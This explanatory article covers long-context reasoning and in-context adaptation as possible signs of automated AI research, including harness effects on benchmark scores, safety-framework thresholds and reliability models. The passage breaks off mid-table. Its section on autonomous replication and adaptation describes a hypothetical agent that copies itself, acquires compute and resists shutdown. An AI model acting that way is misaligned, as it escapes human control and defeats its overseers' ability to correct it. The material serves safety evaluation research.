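# Long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation as signals of AI autonomy

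## Long context, in-context adaptation and tests of autonomy

Long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation are two abilities of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Long-context reasoning means drawing correct conclusions from material spread over a very long input or work history. In-context adaptation means changing behaviour in response to instructions, examples or feedback given during use, while the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) stay the same. AI developers and outside evaluators track both abilities to judge how close a model is to doing AI research without people. Such a model might speed up the development of its successors.

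### Tokens and the context window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that one token is four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. The exact count varies by model. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that reasoning models also use tokens for internal working that never appears in the answer.

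The context window is all the text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the far larger body of text the model was trained on. Leading models now have windows of about a million tokens. Morph, a software vendor, gives that figure for the current Claude models in its guide *Claude Context Window Size (2026)*, though a million tokens holds less text on the newer ones. Another vendor, Beam AI, gives 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the usual rule of thumb, a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or seven or eight ordinary novels.

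Anthropic warns that a model's accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in its context grows, an effect developers call context rot. The size of the context window limits how much text a model can consult, but buyers and evaluators have to test separately how well it reasons over that text.

### Finding a fact and reasoning over the whole

Suppose a laboratory keeps a log of 400 training runs. A model can answer "What was the learning rate in run 212?" by finding one line of the log. But to answer "Which of our changes since March made the results worse?", it has to compare many runs, notice that two of the changes were always made together, and discard a run that a later entry shows to be faulty.

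METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, draws much the same distinction in defining a long task. The criterion in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is whether the work could be split up. A thousand helpers could each search a separate part of a ten-million-word haystack for needles without knowing what the others had read. Debugging a complex system is hard to split up, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A high score at finding needles in a haystack of any length is therefore weak evidence of debugging ability.

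### Adaptation within a session and beyond it

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Suppose an agent has to enter orders in an unfamiliar booking tool without a manual. The tool rejects its first call because of the date format. The agent puts the day before the month, and the tool accepts the date but rejects the quantity because it lacks a unit. The agent adds the unit and the third call succeeds. It then gets the date and unit right on the first try for every later order. The model's weights haven't changed, but its context now contains the two failed calls and their error messages, which influence its next output. In a new session, the same agent would probably get the date wrong again.

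ARC-AGI-3 provides a real and much harder case. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and even the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording the positions of objects, inferred rules and unfinished plans. ARC Prize also counted actions to measure how much experience a player needed to understand the game. In one of its two set-ups, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median human who finished the same level.

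How long such learning lasts depends on where the system stores it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by where they store what they learn.

| Level | What carries the experience | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; the system treats each query independently | Not at all |
| In-context | The context window | Until the session ends |
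| Storage-based | An external store, such as a memory feature or a folder of notes | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based | Changed weights, or a changed architecture of the agent | Across sessions |

Pacchiardi and colleagues model the system's output to an input $x$ as a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, where $z_{s,t}$ is the system's internal state (its memories, the conversation so far and its weights) after turn $t$ of session $s$. In a frozen system $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every turn and session, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers. At the other levels, the distribution can change over time or differ between users. Ordinary testing assumes that the distribution is fixed, so they want evaluators to follow a system over time as well as test it at release.

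*Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple example of the external store. After a successful run, a model reads the record and writes at most three lessons of one to three sentences each, leaving out names and values specific to that task. A separate prompt covers failed runs. Changing the weights after release is still mostly limited to research. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude the release of a new model version because the developer decides to make that change and the system does not adapt by itself.

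The paper calls all three kinds of adaptation "continual learning". A narrower sense of the term, which is more useful for discussing autonomy, covers only adaptation that outlasts the session, since projects that run for weeks will usually outlast any one session. Adaptation can also make a model worse. The paper lists cases where a long conversation reduces a model's accuracy or weakens the effects of its safety training.

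### The model and its harness

A model by itself only turns text into text. The software around it that supplies tools, memory and handling of context is the harness, or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) is blunt about the consequence: whoever evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. (The same guide uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the infrastructure that runs and grades the tests.)

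The harness matters most when a task doesn't fit in the context window. The crudest remedy is truncation, where the harness drops the oldest messages. With compaction, it replaces the earlier history with a summary. It can also give the agent files. In one set-up that ARC Prize describes, Astra could run code and save its work. For a maze game, it built separate programs for navigation, combat and patrol movements, plus one that checked its predictions against what happened. These methods change what is in the window when the agent makes a decision, but they don't enlarge the window.

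The way a harness handles context can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared two harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from an incomplete record. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

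ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the developer's explanation for its own product's low score, which would deserve some suspicion without other evidence. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, and 96.7% in that harness even with the reasoning setting at "none". ARC Prize now publishes both figures. It says the first shows how models compare through one minimal interface, and the second shows how well a model does with the context tools its maker designed for it.

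Readers who miss this distinction misread the scores. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% that the site had itself published. Sol's figure came from the standard harness and Astra's from a different one, so much of the apparent leap in ability to learn a new game came from changing the software around the model.

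### Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and time horizons

Ordinary benchmarks test whether a model can do a task, while dangerous-capability evaluations test whether it can do something that would call for extra safeguards, which depends on who is using it and what else they have. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is the money, skill, equipment and access the actor uses to climb towards it. On this view, the evaluation should measure which missing rungs the model supplies.

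His example from biology shows that a test score can be a poor guide to actual harm. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found that access to the models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

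A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance in a safety framework or a law, that triggers further duties for the developer. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI research. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold when overall progress in capabilities is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Because the threshold concerns the pace of a whole laboratory, a score for long-context reasoning or adaptation is relevant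 only when combined with an argument about how such abilities would affect that pace.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR's statistical model gives an AI agent a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. It measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justified the focus on length by observing that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

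### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether these abilities are reliable signs of autonomy may be asking any of three questions, which must be answered separately: whether the model succeeds consistently, whether the test measures the ability consistently, or whether the ability predicts autonomy at all.

Agents behave differently from run to run, and Anthropic's guide describes two ways to measure their consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$ at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, written pass@k. The chance that all $k$ tries succeed is $p^k$, written pass^k. At $p = 0.75$ and three tries, the values are 98% and 42%. A mathematician who can check each proof may care only about pass@k, but someone who leaves an agent unsupervised has to care about pass^k.

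An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks that vary, its average is 50%, and its chance of three successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{8}$, or about 38%. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the average would be the same, but the chance of three in a row would be 12.5%. So an agent with a 50% time horizon doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each task of that length, and repeating a task helps only when the outcome varies.

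Evaluators often use one model to grade another's work, and the grader can score the same work differently each time. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents write reusable skills for themselves, had a model grade the same items twice. The rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.76 for whether a skill would run properly and 0.61 for whether it was safe, where 1 would mean the same order both times. The safety scores differed by only 0.10 on average, so the low correlation may be due to items having such similar scores that tiny changes reorder them. Either way, a small difference between two systems on such a scale is weak evidence that one is better.

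Strong models are also harder to measure, because a test needs some tasks that they fail. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for setting the upper bound. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem remains.

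The hardest of the three questions is whether the ability predicts autonomy, and better measurement alone will not answer it. Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter harness stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting. ARC Prize still declines to infer general intelligence from them, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world situations lack. METR makes a similar point about its own tasks, which are "cleaner" than paid work because they come with full instructions and a program can check the result.

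Some evidence suggests that models do worse when their work is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and METR staff found none of them useful. Success also varies by task within one laboratory's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them.

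## Why evaluators treat these abilities as precursors to automated AI research

Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest training recipe makes a model worse at arithmetic. A researcher might run forty experiments over two weeks to find out why. On the fourth day, one experiment rules out the main suspected cause, a change in the training data, and most of the original plan becomes pointless. Nobody could have written the right plan on the first day, because it depended on that result. By the second week, there are more logs, charts, code changes and abandoned ideas than anyone could restate to a newcomer.

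The case for watching long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation generalises from projects like this one:

1. A research project lasts days or weeks and produces more material than anyone can restate at each step.
2. Its course turns on results that nobody knew beforehand, so neither the model's training data nor its opening instructions can contain them.
3. A system that does the project alone must therefore keep track of a long history and change course when new results come in.
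4. A laboratory can run many copies of such a system at once, as far as its supply of chips allows, and can set them to work on AI research.
5. Their work would speed up the making of the next models, which might be better researchers still.

If a person has to remind the agent that the data change is harmless, or tell it to drop the old plan, that person is still doing part of the research. An agent that needs no such help differs from one more good scientist because it can be copied. OpenAI already says its agents do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

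Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the usual name for the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved. In the same post, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI writes, "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". The company says it fears that without safeguards AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise it.

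### From self-copying agents to automated researchers

In 2023, evaluators worried more about AI agents escaping than about agents automating research. They studied what an agent would need to survive on its own, an ability they called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). In the scenario they imagined, the agent runs in an unmonitored data centre with a copy of its own weights, an internet connection and a little money. To count as capable of ARA, it has to earn more than it spends, buy computing power, install working copies of itself and plausibly resist attempts to shut it down.

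"Adaptation" here meant coping with changes in the world since training, such as a website closing, a rival undercutting the agent's trade in machine-written e-books, or a few banks tightening their identity checks. An agent that can only follow memorised steps fails at the first such change. So the ability to learn during use was part of the threat from the start, even though research was not yet anyone's main concern.

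Nobody could safely test the whole of ARA, so researchers broke it into tasks. They expected almost any system capable of ARA to manage the easy ones, such as opening email and cloud accounts, installing an open model on a rented server and fixing a small bug in its own browsing tool. Harder tasks included building a booking website that a client would pay about $2,000 for, and fine-tuning a small model to extend its context window from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens (context windows now reach a million). Failing the easy tasks was good evidence that a system was not capable of ARA, but passing them all proved little, because they didn't test whether it could make money or get past serious obstacles.

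By March 2024, when METR published an example protocol for testing autonomy, the emphasis had begun to shift toward automated AI research. The protocol covered systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. METR worried about agents that rent their own chips, but thought that AI systems doing AI research autonomously "might be of even greater concern".

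METR graded the tasks by how long a person needs for them, from one minute to 256 hours, with each level about four times as long as the one below. The bottom level has quick look-ups. Replicating machine-learning papers comes at 4 to 16 hours, and at the top the agent has to find a weakness in a network and write a worm to exploit it. If $s_\ell$ is the agent's average success rate at level $\ell$, its overall level $L$ and horizon $H$, in hours, are

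$$L = \sum_{\ell=0}^{6} s_\ell, \qquad H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

This calculation is simpler than the one behind METR's later time horizons, and METR's own worked examples show a problem with it. One hypothetical agent does well on tasks of up to 16 hours but never completes anything longer, which gives it a horizon of 8.2 hours. Another fails more often on the short tasks but completes a fifth of those that take 64 to 256 hours, and its horizon is only 2.8 hours. If the worry is long unsupervised projects, the agent with the lower score may be more alarming. METR conceded that human hours are "not a great metric" of either difficulty for models or risk.

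Developers' thresholds went through a similar change. Anthropic's early autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, according to the version history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company split its threshold for AI research into a lower one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating the rate at which models scale. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

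### What the current frameworks track

The relevant threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. The company says it chose this domain because AI research suits current systems and is easier to assess, and because faster AI progress could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

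The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles as described in the previous section. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which is a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate of progress would mean a gain of about 81-fold in a year. Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress. The earlier rate used for comparison must have lasted at least three model generations.

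Once this line is crossed, Anthropic must seek outside review of its risk report if it has removed important material from the public version. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it also promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of AI self-improvement capability. A model is "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. OpenAI first applied this version of the framework to o3 and o4-mini, and placed both below High.

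OpenAI uses "Critical" to mean fully automated AI research, and gives a leading and a lagging indicator of it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a jump between model generations, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example), with that pace kept up for several months. At that pace, about three new generations would arrive in three months, before the lagging indicator had clearly been met. An earlier sign would be very useful, because a developer that reached Critical would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

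OpenAI's framework separates long-range autonomy from self-improvement. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions" sufficient for a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Until 2025, both belonged with ARA to a single category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI split the category because self-improvement needs different tests and poses a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track. It judged the threat models for long-range autonomy and ARA less mature, so it made them research categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical levels. If a model with long-range autonomy is already High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI must also report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI therefore monitors long-range autonomy mainly because it makes other dangers worse, and the framework doesn't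 treat it as a step towards automated research.

The framework may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still used it to class its newest model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, for machine-learning research. The first covers a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The second covers a model that can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

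GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Regulation now influences company frameworks too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The European texts come closest to naming one of the two abilities, in-context adaptation. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, including the model's size, training compute, adaptability to new, distinct tasks and level of autonomy. The code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, lists more capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk, including adaptive learning of new tasks, operating autonomously, long-horizon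 planning and automating AI research.

| Text | What it covers | Long-context reasoning | In-context adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Replacing its research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | Implied | Implied |
| OpenAI's framework, self-improvement | Research assistants for everyone; then fully automated research | Implied | Implied |
| OpenAI's framework, long-range autonomy | Long sequences of actions without human direction | Implied, more directly | Implied |
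| Google DeepMind's framework | Accelerating AI progress, or automating a research team | Implied | Implied |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Criteria for systemic risk | Absent | Named, as adaptability to new tasks |
| EU code of practice | Capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk | Implied by long-horizon planning | Named, as adaptive learning of new tasks |

Even the European wording is broader than in-context adaptation, since a model could also learn a new task through changes to its weights. The code lists adaptive learning and automated AI research together without saying that either leads to the other, and it is evaluators who make that inference. The developers' thresholds describe outcomes, such as replacing a workforce or speeding up a laboratory's work, but don't specify which abilities would produce them.

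### Measuring the pace of progress directly

If the danger lies in acceleration, a laboratory could measure acceleration directly. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note that the research group Forethought published for feedback, makes this its main proposal. It sets the danger line at AI that makes a laboratory's software progress three times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2023. Software progress here means any improvement that doesn't come from more computing power, including better algorithms, data, prompts and harnesses.

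Suppose a laboratory used to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every 12 months. At three times that pace, each halving would take four months, so after a year the same ability would need an eighth of the compute. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no increase in training compute, but starting from a far more capable system.

The warning comes earlier, when progress reaches double its usual speed. In the same example, the laboratory would look for an eightfold fall in compute needs over 18 months, which would normally take three years. It would measure every two months and use staff surveys and randomised trials to determine whether AI was the cause. If it saw the warning, it would pause development unless it had already put strong protective measures in place.

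These proposals set different thresholds for how much research must speed up. A laboratory moving at three times its old pace would have passed Anthropic's doubling and reached Forethought's danger threshold, but would be well short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's lagging indicator. The proposals also measure slightly different things, since Anthropic counts overall capabilities, Forethought only software, and OpenAI the time between model generations. Still, evaluators who agreed on every measurement could disagree about whether the laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold.

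Measuring the pace of AI progress avoids having to guess which abilities matter, but it takes time. An 18-month window is long, although Forethought would accept a year's progress within six months if AI were very likely the cause. If acceleration is sudden, progress may go from double to triple speed in almost no time, and the warning would come too late to help. Forethought would therefore keep an ability test as a second warning. A laboratory might choose ten AI research tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them on its own won't accelerate progress much. The test only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail it and still triple the pace, so it doesn't need to predict the size of the acceleration.

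A newer proposal uses neither measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures as logarithms of perplexity on private OpenAI code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. Developers would agree not to go below some value until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

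Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but a limit on it would miss some gains in ability. Pachocki acknowledged that letting a model reason at length raises its abilities without lowering its perplexity. The limit would also miss changes to the harness, such as the two settings that almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its weights. This is a serious gap for long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation, which depend heavily on what the harness keeps in context.

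### Are the abilities necessary?

A system might manage a long project even if none of its models reason well over a long history. The harness could give each agent a two-page summary, let it work for two hours, have it update the summary, and shut it down. The next agent would start from the new summary. Human laboratories work similarly, since no scientist remembers the full log of a project.

The agent then has to rely on its summary. In the arithmetic problem, an agent might write "data change tested, no effect" on the second day and leave out that the run crashed halfway. The omission seems harmless until the second week, when every other explanation has failed and someone has to doubt the summary, go back to the raw logs and notice the crash. Notes work well when their writer knows what will matter later, and in research the writer often doesn't. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are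 consistent with this. It did well using its own notes, though in games with fixed rules, and did much better in the harness that also preserved its reasoning.

Search can also substitute for adaptation. A laboratory could start a thousand short-lived agents, each with a different fixed idea, and have a program keep whichever result scores best. The search can improve its results even though no single agent learns anything. This works when a program can score each attempt in minutes, but it becomes prohibitively expensive when each attempt is a two-week training run, and it fails when nobody knows how to score the result.

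Substitutes such as notes and search move these abilities from the model to the system around it. The system still has to connect a crash on day two with a puzzle on day ten, and stop a thousand agents from exploring a dead end. So the claim that automated AI research requires these abilities holds up fairly well for a whole system working alone, but poorly for any one model inside it. An evaluator who tests only the model could miss a system that makes up for the model's weaknesses with good notes and extensive search.

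A stronger objection is that the argument concerns systems that work alone, which not all the thresholds require. OpenAI's High level describes assistants for human researchers. Anthropic, which still employs researchers, thinks it may soon meet its own threshold, a doubling of progress. That doubling could happen in a laboratory where people decide what to try each day and agents write the code. The people would keep track of the project over time and change the plan when needed, so progress could double even if the agents had neither ability at the scale of a whole project.

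In 2024, METR listed as an open question whether a few narrow capabilities would be enough to double the pace of AI progress, or whether AI would have to automate the whole research process. It also asked how the answer might change if AI's strengths and weaknesses differed from those of human researchers. The answer matters a great deal for Forethought's second alarm, because a laboratory can be reassured by a model failing the test only if such a model can't triple the pace.

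### Are they sufficient?

Besides memory and adaptation, research takes judgement about what to try and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Without that judgement, an agent could remember every experiment and respond sensibly to every result, but still spend two weeks on a question not worth asking. The booking tool in the previous section rejected a bad date and gave the reason. A training run usually returns less helpful feedback, such as a score 0.3% lower than last week's, which may be noise. An agent that adapts quickly when feedback is clear might respond to that noise just as quickly.

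Models designed useless evaluations for METR, which gives this objection some force, because designing a new evaluation depends on knowing what is worth finding out.

A simple model shows how much the missing judgement could matter. Suppose the steps of a project happen one after another, and AI does a fraction $f$ of the work in no time at all while the rest takes as long as before. The project then runs

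$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. Tripling the pace requires $f = \frac{2}{3}$. At $f = \frac{3}{4}$ the project goes four times as fast, and it can't go faster however many copies of the agent the laboratory runs, because the remaining quarter is the part they can't do. In reality, the automated work takes some time too, so the required share is higher. Forethought's own estimate, that a threefold acceleration would probably need AI to automate more than three-quarters of research tasks, is in line with this.

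If the remaining quarter is choosing what to try, the laboratory would still have to wait for its senior staff to make those choices, even if agents became excellent at long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation. Part of the remainder may also be waiting for experiments to finish on a limited supply of chips. Improving the agents' memory would not shorten that wait directly, but better judgement could help by reducing the number of wasted runs.

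Judgement may not be so separate from the other two abilities, though. Much of research taste seems to come from having seen many experiments succeed and fail. A system that could reason over the records of ten thousand past experiments, and update its expectations after each new one, might pick better experiments than a person who remembers a few hundred. This is speculation, and the poor evaluation designs are evidence against it for now. But if judgement develops from these abilities, progress on them would be more worrying than the objection implies.

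### Why a precursor can still be worth watching

Defenders of these tests can accept most of this and still argue that a precursor is useful if it usually comes before automated research and is easier to measure, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient. METR described its protocol as "intended only as a conservative early warning". It designed the protocol so that a small team could run it in about a month, compared with 18 months for Forethought's measurements. The run would cost a few million dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

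The intended response to an alarm is also mild, so false alarms are acceptable. METR recommended that when a model reaches the level of concern, the developer should often pause and build better, more targeted tests before taking expensive measures against a danger that may not exist. Anthropic has similarly written that it "may be sensible" to add earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger lighter versions of its safeguards.

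This reply is more convincing for high scores than for low ones. A high score on an imperfect precursor is a fair reason to look more closely, but a low score is reassuring only if automated research, or a sharp acceleration of research with people still involved, is unlikely without the ability. Anyone who wants to use a model's failure on a test as proof of safety therefore still has to answer the necessity objection.

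An early-warning test also becomes less useful once models pass its threshold. In 2024, METR proposed one threshold it thought it could defend, which was that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer then scaled it up fourfold. METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, using a different calculation. The one-hour threshold can therefore no longer provide that reassurance about a leading model, and evaluators need a harder test. METR also foresaw that a developer replacing its tests just after a model has reached the level of concern would be under intense pressure to design new ones that put the model below that level. It wanted independent experts and, where possible, the public to examine the replacements.

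## What theory predicts about reliability over long tasks

A two-week research project contains hundreds of steps, and an agent working alone has to get through all of them. The simplest theory of its chances treats each step as a separate risk. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can never repair an error, it completes $n$ steps with probability

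$$S(n) = p^n.$$

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability $p = 0.99$, its chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps. At $p = 0.999$, that takes about 693 steps. Someone watching both agents for a few steps would probably see no errors, even though the second can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. When errors are rare, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is close to $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Time horizons can therefore grow very fast while per-step accuracy improves only slightly.

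The formula assumes that steps are equally hard and that a single error ruins the task. In real work, a mislabelled chart may do no harm, while a misread instruction on the third step can spoil the next fifty steps. The formula is still a useful baseline because departures from it may show how agents fail.

### Ord's half-life model

It is hard to say what counts as one step of a research project. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring tasks in human time, as METR does. He assumes that the agent's chance of failing in the next human-minute stays the same however far it has got. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. Success at length $t$ is then

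$$S(t) = 0.5^{t/T},$$

where $T$ is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether one describes the work as a single 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones.

The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate $q$:

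$$t_q = T\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Halving the failure rate doubles all four horizons. That would explain why METR's revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found nearly the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days).

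Ord judged, without a formal test, that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, although his has one adjustable number per agent and METR's has two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must pass, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

### The prediction for Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, but METR has examined the shape of its curve closely. METR (2026) puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long, or about 3.9 hours. METR's estimate is about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon. (Its note gives 1 hour 16 minutes after a correction that raised the figure by 9%.)

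METR's curve can accommodate this gap because its steepness can vary:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the curve flatter. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

Some of the flatness may come from the measurement. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there can flatten the whole curve. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve, the 80% horizon nearly doubled and the 50% horizon fell by a quarter.

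Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that a single tester's time is within about a factor of three of a task's true length in 80% of cases. Some tasks labelled as one hour therefore take three, and the agent's failures on them are counted as failures on one-hour tasks. An error that multiplied every human time by the same factor would shift both horizons without changing their ratio.

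| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, starting from 12 hours | 12 h | 3.9 h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 2025 figures | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve | 12 h | about 70 min | 0.10 |
| Opus 4.6, all tasks under 15 minutes set to success | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 0.24 |
| Opus 4.6, corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
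| Opus 4.6, same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 0.19 |

The last row deserves some weight because, of METR's alternatives, a curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The ratio of 0.10 for Opus 4.6 is therefore probably too low. But every measured ratio in the table is below 0.32, and in METR's 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models. Measurement error may not fully explain why the ratios fall below 0.32.

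### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

A pooled curve can be flat even if the agent fails at a constant rate on every task. Suppose a test suite has two kinds of task, in equal numbers at every length. The agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard kind and 100 hours on the easy kind. An evaluator who can't tell them apart plots a single success rate for each length, with $t$ in hours:

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.5^{\,t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.5^{\,t/100}.$$

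| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Pooled success |
|---|---|---|---|
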